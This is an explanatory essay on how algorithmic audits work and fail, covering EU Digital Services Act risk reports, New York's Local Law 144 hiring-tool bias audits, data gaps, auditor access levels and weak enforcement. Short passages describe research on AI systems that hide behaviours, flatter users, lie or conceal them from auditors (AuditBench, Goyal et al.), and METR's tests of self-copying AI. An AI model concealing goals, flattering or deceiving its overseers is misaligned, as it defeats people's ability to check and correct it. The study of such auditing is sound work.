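It is hard to know how far this pattern extends. Of the four platforms, KPMG audited only TikTok, so the difference could be due to either the firm or the platform. The researchers also read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests. They favour a different method, in which auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds. They acknowledge that professional auditors might see the weaknesses differently.

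By the 2026 round, companies had a more specific benchmark for at least one subject, the protection of minors, because the Commission had published guidelines on it in July 2025. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compared their own measures with these guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Not all of the year's reports were out when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines.

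Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore reject the reasoning of the platform that hired it on an important question. The guidelines may have made this easier, but FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, when companies were paying less attention to the guidelines.

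### Which harms auditors look for

An auditor can only find harms within the scope of the audit. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability and paid much less attention to other ethical principles. These three subjects are easier to turn into technical tests than most, and regulators had emphasised them. An auditor might therefore check whether a bank's loan model treats men and women equally, protects their data and gives reasons for its decisions, but never check whether the loans leave people with debts they can't repay.

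Some auditors were uneasy about this. One American auditor said that promoting technical tools as a solution gives a "false illusion that we can engineer our way out of these problems". Schiff and colleagues also cite a warning by Raji and colleagues that risk management methods may miss wider effects on society, including those that develop as people and AI systems interact.

Different auditors also look for different dangers. Terzis and colleagues compare METR, a non-profit that tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive without human help, with Fiddler Auditor, a tool that tests models with principles such as fairness and privacy in mind. A company could get a good result on one set of concerns and learn nothing about the other. The Digital Services Act's risk categories are so broad that an auditor's priorities could determine what an audit covers.

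Companies make comparable choices in their risk assessments. The Commission is investigating X over the risk that its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that X treated them mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. An auditor who accepted this description might examine how quickly X removes the images but not look closely enough at whether X's own product creates them. Other companies widened their assessments, with Snapchat adding the recruitment of children into crime and Google adding people's use of AI when they are thinking about suicide.

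### Whose views auditors ask for

The people who commission an audit are seldom those the system could harm most. Under ASB 018, validation should give a laboratory's "customers" confidence in the evidence. Jin and colleagues take "customers" to mean those who pay for the laboratory's services, such as prosecutors. A defendant has more to lose from a false positive than a prosecutor does, but isn't a customer. None of the five reports mentioned even the customers' needs.

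Auditors who work for companies rarely talk to the public. Schiff and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including limited resources, fear for the company's reputation, trade secrets and a lack of good models for involving outsiders.

On paper, the Digital Services Act gives the public a larger role by inviting platforms to consult groups affected by systemic risks when they write their assessments. Terzis and colleagues consider this clearer than the equivalent wording in data protection law. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the law does not provide for public participation in the audits themselves, although approved researchers can request data from platforms. The audit rules do require auditors to consider the groups most affected by each risk. Before an election, these might include women politicians targeted by disinformation campaigns. A campaign against a few dozen candidates could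 be very damaging but hardly change a platform's overall figures.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam consulted the people its system would affect. A 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the case. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications that officials should investigate for errors or fraud. It hoped that a carefully designed model would be fairer than caseworkers' judgement.

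Amsterdam tested the model for bias and asked a council representing welfare recipients for its views. The council's members objected to using an algorithm at all to decide which applicants deserved suspicion, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

An early version of the model had wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the model on real applications, it was biased against different groups, including Dutch nationals and women. It also was not clearly better than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

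Amsterdam stopped the project because of the pilot's results, not because of the consultation. It had decided what the model should achieve and was prepared to give it up if it failed, and none of the DNA laboratories wrote down as much. The council had a different objection, that even a perfectly unbiased model would treat some honest applicants as suspects. No fairness metric can settle whether a city should accept that. Officials might still have saved the cost of the pilot if they had given the objection more weight.

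### The case for leaving standards loose

Precise standards also have drawbacks. A test that a regulator sets today may no longer fit the technology in two years, but auditors may keep using it because the rules require it. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises inconsistent audits, but it also warns that rigid rules might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms. Sekwenz and colleagues likewise doubt that a single method could work for every platform and risk.

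Content moderation shows why judgement matters. Sekwenz and colleagues imagine a post that says "yes, let's do that", which looks harmless until one sees that it replies to antisemitic statements. Another post may repeat a hateful phrase to argue against it. If a standard required auditors to count forbidden words, they would misjudge both posts.

Terzis and colleagues argue that the audits the Digital Services Act seems to call for need creative methods, such as setting up fake accounts to see what a platform shows them. They fear that large accounting firms will turn auditing into a routine service and leave out whatever doesn't fit that routine. On this view, a detailed standard written too early could protect the firms' existing methods from competition.

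Loose standards can also work when someone else reviews the result. Terzis and colleagues mention the audit documents for police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales, and for the algorithm that set exam grades there during the COVID-19 pandemic. These documents followed no set standard, but they concerned particular decisions by public bodies, and a court could assess whether the work was appropriate. An audit that a company commissions every year is less likely to get such scrutiny.

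These are good reasons not to impose the same threshold on everyone. They are weaker as a defence of ASB 018, because Jin and colleagues do not say that it needed a uniform threshold. A laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures has no reason to test the software on them, but it could still state the largest mixture it intends to analyse and the error rate it would accept, and then report whether the software met that rate. Letting laboratories choose their own limits may be sensible, but the standard did not require them to set any.

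Sekwenz and colleagues propose a way for auditors to use judgement openly. Auditors would write a codebook for each risk, explaining what counts as a violation. At least two people would then classify each post separately, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. The auditors would publish how often the coders agreed. For illegal content the codebook could start from the law, but for a risk such as harm to elections the auditors would have to write their own rules. A high rate of agreement would show that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right, because two careful coders could agree on every post while using a codebook that left out the harm users were complaining about.

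## What data auditors get and what their numbers show

Local Law 144 gives every auditor in New York the same formula, which should make the audits easier to compare than audits of social media platforms. To use the formula, an auditor must know who applied, how the tool treated them, and their sex and race. Auditors often lack some of this information, and how they handle the gaps can change the result.

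In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They collected 44 reports from 31 organisations and counted 116 audits in them, since a report may cover several tools or jobs. They probably missed some because the city keeps no central collection. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has criticised hiring algorithms, but anyone can check their public dataset.

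### Whose applicants the auditors studied

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real use of the tool. Another 16 per cent used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9 per cent used.

The city defines test data as any data that isn't historical. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. With random scores, about half of each group in a large enough sample will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1, even if the real tool gives all women low scores. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

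Historical data can also mislead, because auditors may pool records from several employers. Suppose one employer interviews everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90. The tool might treat women fairly at the first threshold and badly at the second, but readers couldn't tell from a pooled ratio which employer had the problem. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had published the audit. The law allows that share to be very small, or even zero.

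Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results, down to the number of applicants. The researchers call these "silent duplicates". Pooling data from several employers would explain them, and the law allows it, but a job applicant reading Pfizer's report could easily assume that all the figures were about Pfizer.

Audits of tools that score people can also differ from what happens to applicants, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, of whom 15 are men and five are women, the women's ratio at that threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33. The audit's ratio of 1 would still be correct, but it would not reflect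 the difference in who got interviews.

### What the published ratios show

Fifty-three per cent of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But a single audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two), and some of the groups are tiny, so one ratio may well fall below 0.8 by chance. When the researchers treated the results for sex, race and combined groups as separate sets, 23 per cent of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. Of the sets that did, none was for sex alone, and in 41 per cent a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

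The results look more favourable when counted by individual ratio rather than by audit. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, who examined 386 ratios from 13 reports and found that 96 per cent were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit counts towards the 53 per cent if even one of its ratios is low.

The law requires auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should be higher than 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. An auditor who divides by a different group's rate can make a tool look better than it would under the law's definition. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The third group's ratio should be 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor divides by 0.50 instead, the third group's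 ratio rises to 0.90, which is above the threshold, and the first group's ratio becomes 1.20.

All but one of these audits seem to have come from a single firm, DCI Consulting Group, so they don't show that half of New York's auditors misread the law. DCI audited HireVue tools and combined results in a way that sometimes made another group the basis for comparison. In the remaining audit, the auditor appears to have ignored groups that made up less than 2 per cent of the data when choosing the comparison group. That choice is defensible, because a rate based on five people is a poor basis for comparison. DCI produced a fifth of the reports but a large share of the audits, so its methods strongly affect any percentage of the 116.

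One of the auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* disliked how Local Law 144 defines the comparison between groups. Analysts normally decide which groups to compare before they look at the data. Under the law, they compare every group with whichever did best, and that group may have done best partly by luck. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for this. The auditor also thought the definition made it easier to select figures that would present a tool as unbiased.

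Readers also have to check what "selection" means. For HackerRank's plagiarism detector, the selected applicants are those flagged for suspected cheating, so a high selection rate is bad for a group. Gerchick and colleagues left the detector out of their analysis of the ratios. They also found selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table, and rounding could explain only some of the mismatches.

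### How missing applicants could change a ratio

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. In several audits, they far outnumbered the applicants whose race and sex were known.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. For each group, they imagined that all the applicants with unknown details belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

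Lowest possible selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Highest possible selection rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

They then divided both by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they held fixed. Suppose the tool selected 50 of that group's 100 known applicants, a rate of 0.50, and 45 of a second group's 100 known applicants. Another 50 applicants belong to unknown groups.

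| Unknown applicants who belong to the second group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 45/100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All 50, none selected | 45/150 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All 50, all selected | 95/150 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 25, none selected | 45/125 = 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 25, all selected | 70/125 = 0.56 | 1.12 |

The true ratio behind a calculated 0.90 could therefore be anything from 0.60 to 1.27. If only 13 of the 50 were rejected applicants from the second group, that group's ratio would fall below 0.8. At 1.27, the second group would do better than the first, whose ratio would drop to 0.79.

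In the audits that gave enough information, 70 per cent of the lowest possible ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried the milder assumption that unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as known ones, which in the example would put 25 of them in each group. The share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. This assumption may be too mild, since the research they reviewed on how employers collect such data suggested it was unlikely to hold.

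Both figures are worst cases, in which the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group, so they don't show how many tools discriminate. Rejecting them all would be strange if the tool had selected 45 per cent of the known ones. For a group with hardly any known members, a little missing data makes almost any ratio possible, even if the tool is fair. But an employer's ratio of 0.90 isn't very reassuring if nobody knows the race of a fifth of the applicants.

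Auditors could narrow the range without finding out anyone's race by reporting how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, though the law doesn't require this. If the tool selected 22 of the 50, at most 28 could be rejected members of the second group, and that group's lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

Some auditors drew firm conclusions despite the limits of their data. BABL AI wrote that an Eightfold matching tool had "passed" several standards, although race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. A dashboard by the auditing firm Warden AI marked every result for a Beamery tool in green, although the results were based entirely on test data.

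### Why auditors get poor data

Applicants don't always disclose their race or sex, so even a conscientious employer will have gaps in its records. Many of the other problems come from vendors. Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers, partly because vendors are often outside the city's jurisdiction. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that a vendor can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed also hold applicant data that an auditor may need, but they don't have to share it.

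One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles, and that they had to be "kind of aggressive" with one vendor to obtain data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from the data they needed. When vendors cooperated, they often gave auditors a restricted connection to a database.

Some employers were reluctant to share data too. One auditor had clients who were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results suggested a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the suspicion that they had handed over the wrong data. Some clients had never recorded ethnicity or gender because they considered it too sensitive, and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. But a tool can infer a great deal from a name or a university,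 and without the records nobody can measure whether it does.

Auditors sometimes filled such gaps by guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half of the applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. If an analyst assigned sex at random on that basis, the impact ratio would be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treated women.

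Even with complete records, an auditor could manipulate the results by choosing which rows to include. One auditor said the city's guidance contains almost nothing on how to choose a sample, and that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Groves and colleagues did not find that anyone had done this, but readers of a published audit can't rule it out, because the report gives the totals but not the rows the auditor left out.

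Hiring systems often combine software from several companies, which makes it harder to decide what to audit. Suppose one company's program extracts information from CVs and often fails to recognise foreign degrees. Another company's program ranks applicants and puts those without a degree at the bottom. Each might pass its own audit, but together they would reject qualified immigrants. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. Their paper reviews laws and earlier research, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

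Groves and colleagues warn that American law on computer misuse is unclear about when auditors without a contract may collect data from a website without permission, and that some platforms now charge for access or have withdrawn it. When these auditors do publish, the company can blame their findings on incomplete data. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and its developer disputed the analysis. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher think that better access would prevent many such disputes (*Access Denied*, 2025).

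### How much poor data distorts an audit

Zaccour and colleagues tested this by simulating audits in which they already knew the answer. They used public records on people released on parole in Georgia and on the health insurance of low-income people in New York State. They trained models on part of the data and measured racial gaps in the models' predictions on the rest. Then they damaged the data they had held back from training in various ways and measured the gaps again.

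Small samples could mislead auditors when the real gap was modest. One model labelled Black people as future reoffenders more often than White people, with a gap of about 7 percentage points. The gap appeared reversed in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and about a quarter of samples of 500, so an auditor could report in good faith that the model was slightly biased against White people. Large gaps were much less likely to appear reversed, though small samples could still exaggerate or understate them.

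Incomplete records made audit results less reliable even in large samples. If the auditor had to run the model without one of its most important inputs, a large gap between groups could look much smaller. Missing entries in the disadvantaged group's records also distorted the results, although often not enough to change the auditor's conclusion. When the samples were reasonably large and complete, serious misreadings were very unlikely.

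The worst results came from synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Companies like synthetic data because auditors never see a real person's details, and the consulting firm Deloitte has presented them as a useful tool for audits. But whenever there was a real gap between groups, all four programs that Zaccour and colleagues tried made it look smaller, and one made the groups look equal however large the gap was. This is a strong argument against accepting synthetic data in New York, where the law's broad definition of test data seems to allow them.

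These simulations used about the simplest possible audit task, and the auditor always knew everyone's race. Zaccour and colleagues also introduced only one fault at a time, whereas the New York auditors often faced several at once.

### What black-box access can and cannot establish

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from only a list of applicants and their results, but other questions require examining the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The hiring examples below are invented.

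| Access | What the auditor gets | What an auditor of a hiring tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for chosen inputs | Submit two CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each answer | See that one of two successful candidates came much closer to rejection |
| White-box | The full model, including the ability to retrain it | Look for signs that the model infers applicants' sex |
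| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data or the company's own test results | Discover that the developer trained the model on past employees who were mostly men |

An auditor with black-box access can sometimes prove that a problem exists. If a CV gets a lower score when the name changes from a man's to a woman's, the auditor has found discrimination without knowing anything about the software. But the auditor can't prove that there is no problem, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a tool that ignores names might still mark down anyone who attended a women's college.

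Casper and colleagues describe other limits. An auditor can't test a system's parts separately, so a filter that blocks offensive answers may hide a fault in the underlying model. It is also hard to find out why a system made a particular decision, and the explanations chatbots give often don't match how they arrived at their answers. A company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

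An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers to people who say they are conservative or liberal. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the model's internal calculations contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt to them. However, the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and may miss a trace that is there.

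Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and would benefit from better access, but their main point about black-box testing rests on logic and doesn't depend on who makes it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders who assess the most advanced AI models still often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

### When deeper access helps

More recent experiments suggest that the value of deeper access depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many queries it could make.

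In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how far a model's average predictions for two groups differed. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and let the auditor make between four and 100 queries for each estimate. For reasonably large auditors, making more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

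This suggests that complete applicant records would help New York's audits more than access to the software would. Gerchick and colleagues recommend both. Access to the software would still matter for finding out why a ratio was low.

The second task was to catch a company that cheats by returning the model's answer for someone other than the person the auditor asked about. For example, a hiring company might report the result for a similar man whenever the auditor submits a woman's CV. Goyal and colleagues measured success by how often the auditor would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so an auditor who guessed would score 0.5.

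Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Their average rose by 0.08 when they could see the model's raw score, and by roughly another 0.11, to nearly 0.7, when they could see all its internal layers. Full access made cheating easier to detect, but detection was still far from certain. The models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and better methods might detect more cheating with the same access.

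This problem applies to audits that rely on the company's word, as the pymetrics audit partly did. The pymetrics auditors at least had the source code, and an auditor with only black-box access would be less likely to notice a substitution.

In a third task, auditors had to recognise lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer helped a lot, but access to more layers added little. Auditors with the most data and full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. For some of the new lies, extra access lowered auditors' scores, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the training examples.

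Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, also found that more access doesn't always produce a better audit. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid confessing to them. An AI agent then investigated each model. With an ordinary chat window, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 58 per cent with a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some models but did less well overall, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

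The agent sometimes used a tool too little or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows more thorough audits, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee them, because an auditor also needs the skill to interpret what the access reveals.

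### How companies could share more without giving up secrets

Companies have reasons to restrict auditors' access other than hiding discrimination. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and criminals could misuse it. Records of job applicants or patients contain private information, and European data protection law requires organisations to share no more of it than necessary. Goyal and colleagues note that even with ordinary queries, an outsider can work out how a model is built or extract some of its training data.

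Some companies have argued that auditors don't need deeper access. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than looking at its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google may well have been right about simple measures of unequal results, but its claim is much less convincing when an auditor has to find out why the results are unequal or whether the company is cheating.

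Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. A company could let auditors run their own analyses remotely while the model stays on its servers. It could first give them a mock model and fake data to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. These systems are hard to design because some combinations of harmless-looking results would let an auditor reconstruct the model. A company would also need a way to object to a particular request, and somebody else would have to settle the dispute.

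Another option is to bring auditors into a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Auditors can work more flexibly on site than through a remote connection, but travel makes visits expensive. They could sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit its staff.

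Working on site may also affect auditors' independence. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small number of evaluators who work inside companies and see a lot with a larger number of outsiders who see less but are freer. A secure room would prevent leaks, but a company that controls who enters could still choose not to invite a critical auditor back.

An auditor may not need individual records to check whether groups get different results. Zaccour and colleagues simulated a company that gives auditors only the number of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, after adding a small random amount to each number. The random amounts make it difficult to work out whether any particular person is in the data. With data on 5,000 people or more, the auditor could still measure gaps between groups reliably under strong privacy protection.

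The method works less well for small groups. Adding two to a count of 450 hardly changes anything, but if seven of 17 women advanced, adding two would raise their selection rate from 0.41 to 0.53. Totals also can't explain a gap, and an auditor has to trust the company's counts. They can still be useful evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals of this kind when it investigated the tax authority's software for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

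## What is published and what happens after an audit

Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to fix a biased hiring tool, so an employer may change nothing even if the auditor had complete records and used the right formula. The law's effect therefore depends on what other people do with the results. Groves and colleagues explain in *Auditing Work* that the law's supporters expected job seekers to read the published audits and put pressure on employers and vendors, who would then adopt fairer software. A published low impact ratio might also prompt a discrimination case under other laws.

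For this to work, employers have to publish their audits, and people have to be able to find and understand them. Somebody then has to act on a bad result, and the employer or vendor has to fix the tool or stop using it.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement, so whether a tool is covered depends on both how it works and how recruiters use it. Suppose two retailers buy the same program for ranking applicants. One interviews the applicants ranked highest, while the other tells its recruiters to weigh the ranking equally with work experience and a cover letter. Only the first retailer needs an audit, although the program could give an applicant the same unfair score at both.

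Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Wright and colleagues (2024) add in *Null Compliance* that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption. One published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover the tool.

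### A search for the audits of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know how many employers had published what the law requires. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. The other 124 employers had posted four reports and one notice between them. Of all 391 employers, 11 had posted both.

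The students found no published audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can know whether these employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have had an audit and kept the results private, or put them somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from a lawful exemption.

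The difficulty is the denominator:

Compliance rate = employers that comply ÷ employers that the law covers

The share of covered employers that published an audit report depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covered. The 14 reports would mean a rate of 70 per cent if it covered 20 employers and 7 per cent if it covered 200. The researchers emailed the employers to ask whether the law applied to them, and 23 of the 26 that replied said, perhaps correctly, that it did not.

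The search took place only four months after enforcement began. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The low number of notices is therefore weaker evidence than the low number of audits, because employers have to put audits on their websites.

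Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, over 18 months, but did not find many more audits. They found them for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten of the largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants. But some of that software may only store and sort applications, and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York, so the gap between the two figures can't measure non-compliance either.

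### Reports that are hard to find and easy to lose

The six researchers on Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. The city had no public collection, so they searched careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and sometimes found several reports by following links from one auditor's website.

Employers and auditors also often erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The law allows this because it requires only a summary of the most recent audit. The researchers started saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had saved it properly, so they had to leave it out of their data.

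Many of the surviving reports lacked basic facts. In 86 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62 per cent, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for, information the law does not require.

Cornell's students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Job seekers, who have less time to search, would find it even harder. Employers had put these documents in page footers, menus and lists of frequently asked questions, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31 per cent of the documents that the students thought might be audit reports turned out to be audit reports.

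Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who learned that a tool had an impact ratio of 0.75 for Black candidates would still not know whether the employer's human recruiters were better or worse. Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative to the tool, but doesn't require them to provide one. Often the only real choice is whether to apply, and few people who need a job will decide against applying because of the published ratios.

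Researchers and journalists can make more use of the reports than applicants can. Gerchick and colleagues needed the published tables to discover that some audits used random scores. This benefit of publication depended on a few people being willing to spend hundreds of hours on the work.

### How New York enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, while discrimination cases are a matter for other agencies and the courts.

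In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

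The New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of state and local agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had not set up an effective system, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The most detailed summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells these bias audits, and the law firms that wrote about the findings advise employers on compliance, so all of them stand to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. But their accounts agree on the main findings.

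The state auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read their procedures and tested how the city handled complaints. They also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies with published bias audits. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

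The word "potential" matters because nobody has formally established that these companies broke the law. But differences in interpretation alone can't easily explain the gap between one and 17. The department had a written enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for help, but used neither when it decided whether companies had complied.

The department had also picked the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. Every company on the lists had already posted an audit, so the sample excluded any employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. The review therefore checked only employers that had made some effort to comply.

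### Why there were so few complaints

The department relied on complaints to find the others. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reported that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years.

Part of the reason was that complaints got lost. When the state auditors rang 311, the city's helpline, with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department's website didn't explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool.

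But better call handling would probably not have produced many more complaints. Rejected applicants usually don't know whether software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. If an employer hides its tool, they don't have the evidence they would need to complain. Two complaints in two years are therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

Sources disagree on whether the department could have gone looking for violations. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's audit concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The department's review of 32 companies shows that it could at least check public websites without waiting for a complaint.

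In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record and route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits every year and get technical help from the city's technology office. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

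The department refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had identified. These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations it accepted, because the department still depends on complaints from people who can seldom tell that they have grounds to complain.

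### What has changed in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

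Local Law 144 could benefit from this, but more staff will help only if they look beyond the companies that have already published audits. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions under the law, and Timko and Schmidt describe them as rare. It isn't clear that enforcement has become more common since then. Employers' basic duties were still the same when Cunningham and Witt described them in August 2026.

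New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. A separate bill, which was in committee in May, would create an AI oversight office inside the department with an online complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties.

A separate state audit looked at how the city governs its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and that its technology office said it was reviewing the audit's recommendations.

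### Whether companies repair their systems

The best-known evidence that a public audit can lead to repairs comes from outside New York. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three companies' systems for guessing a person's sex from a photograph that *Gender Shades* had audited. They used the same photographs as the original audit and added two companies it had not covered.

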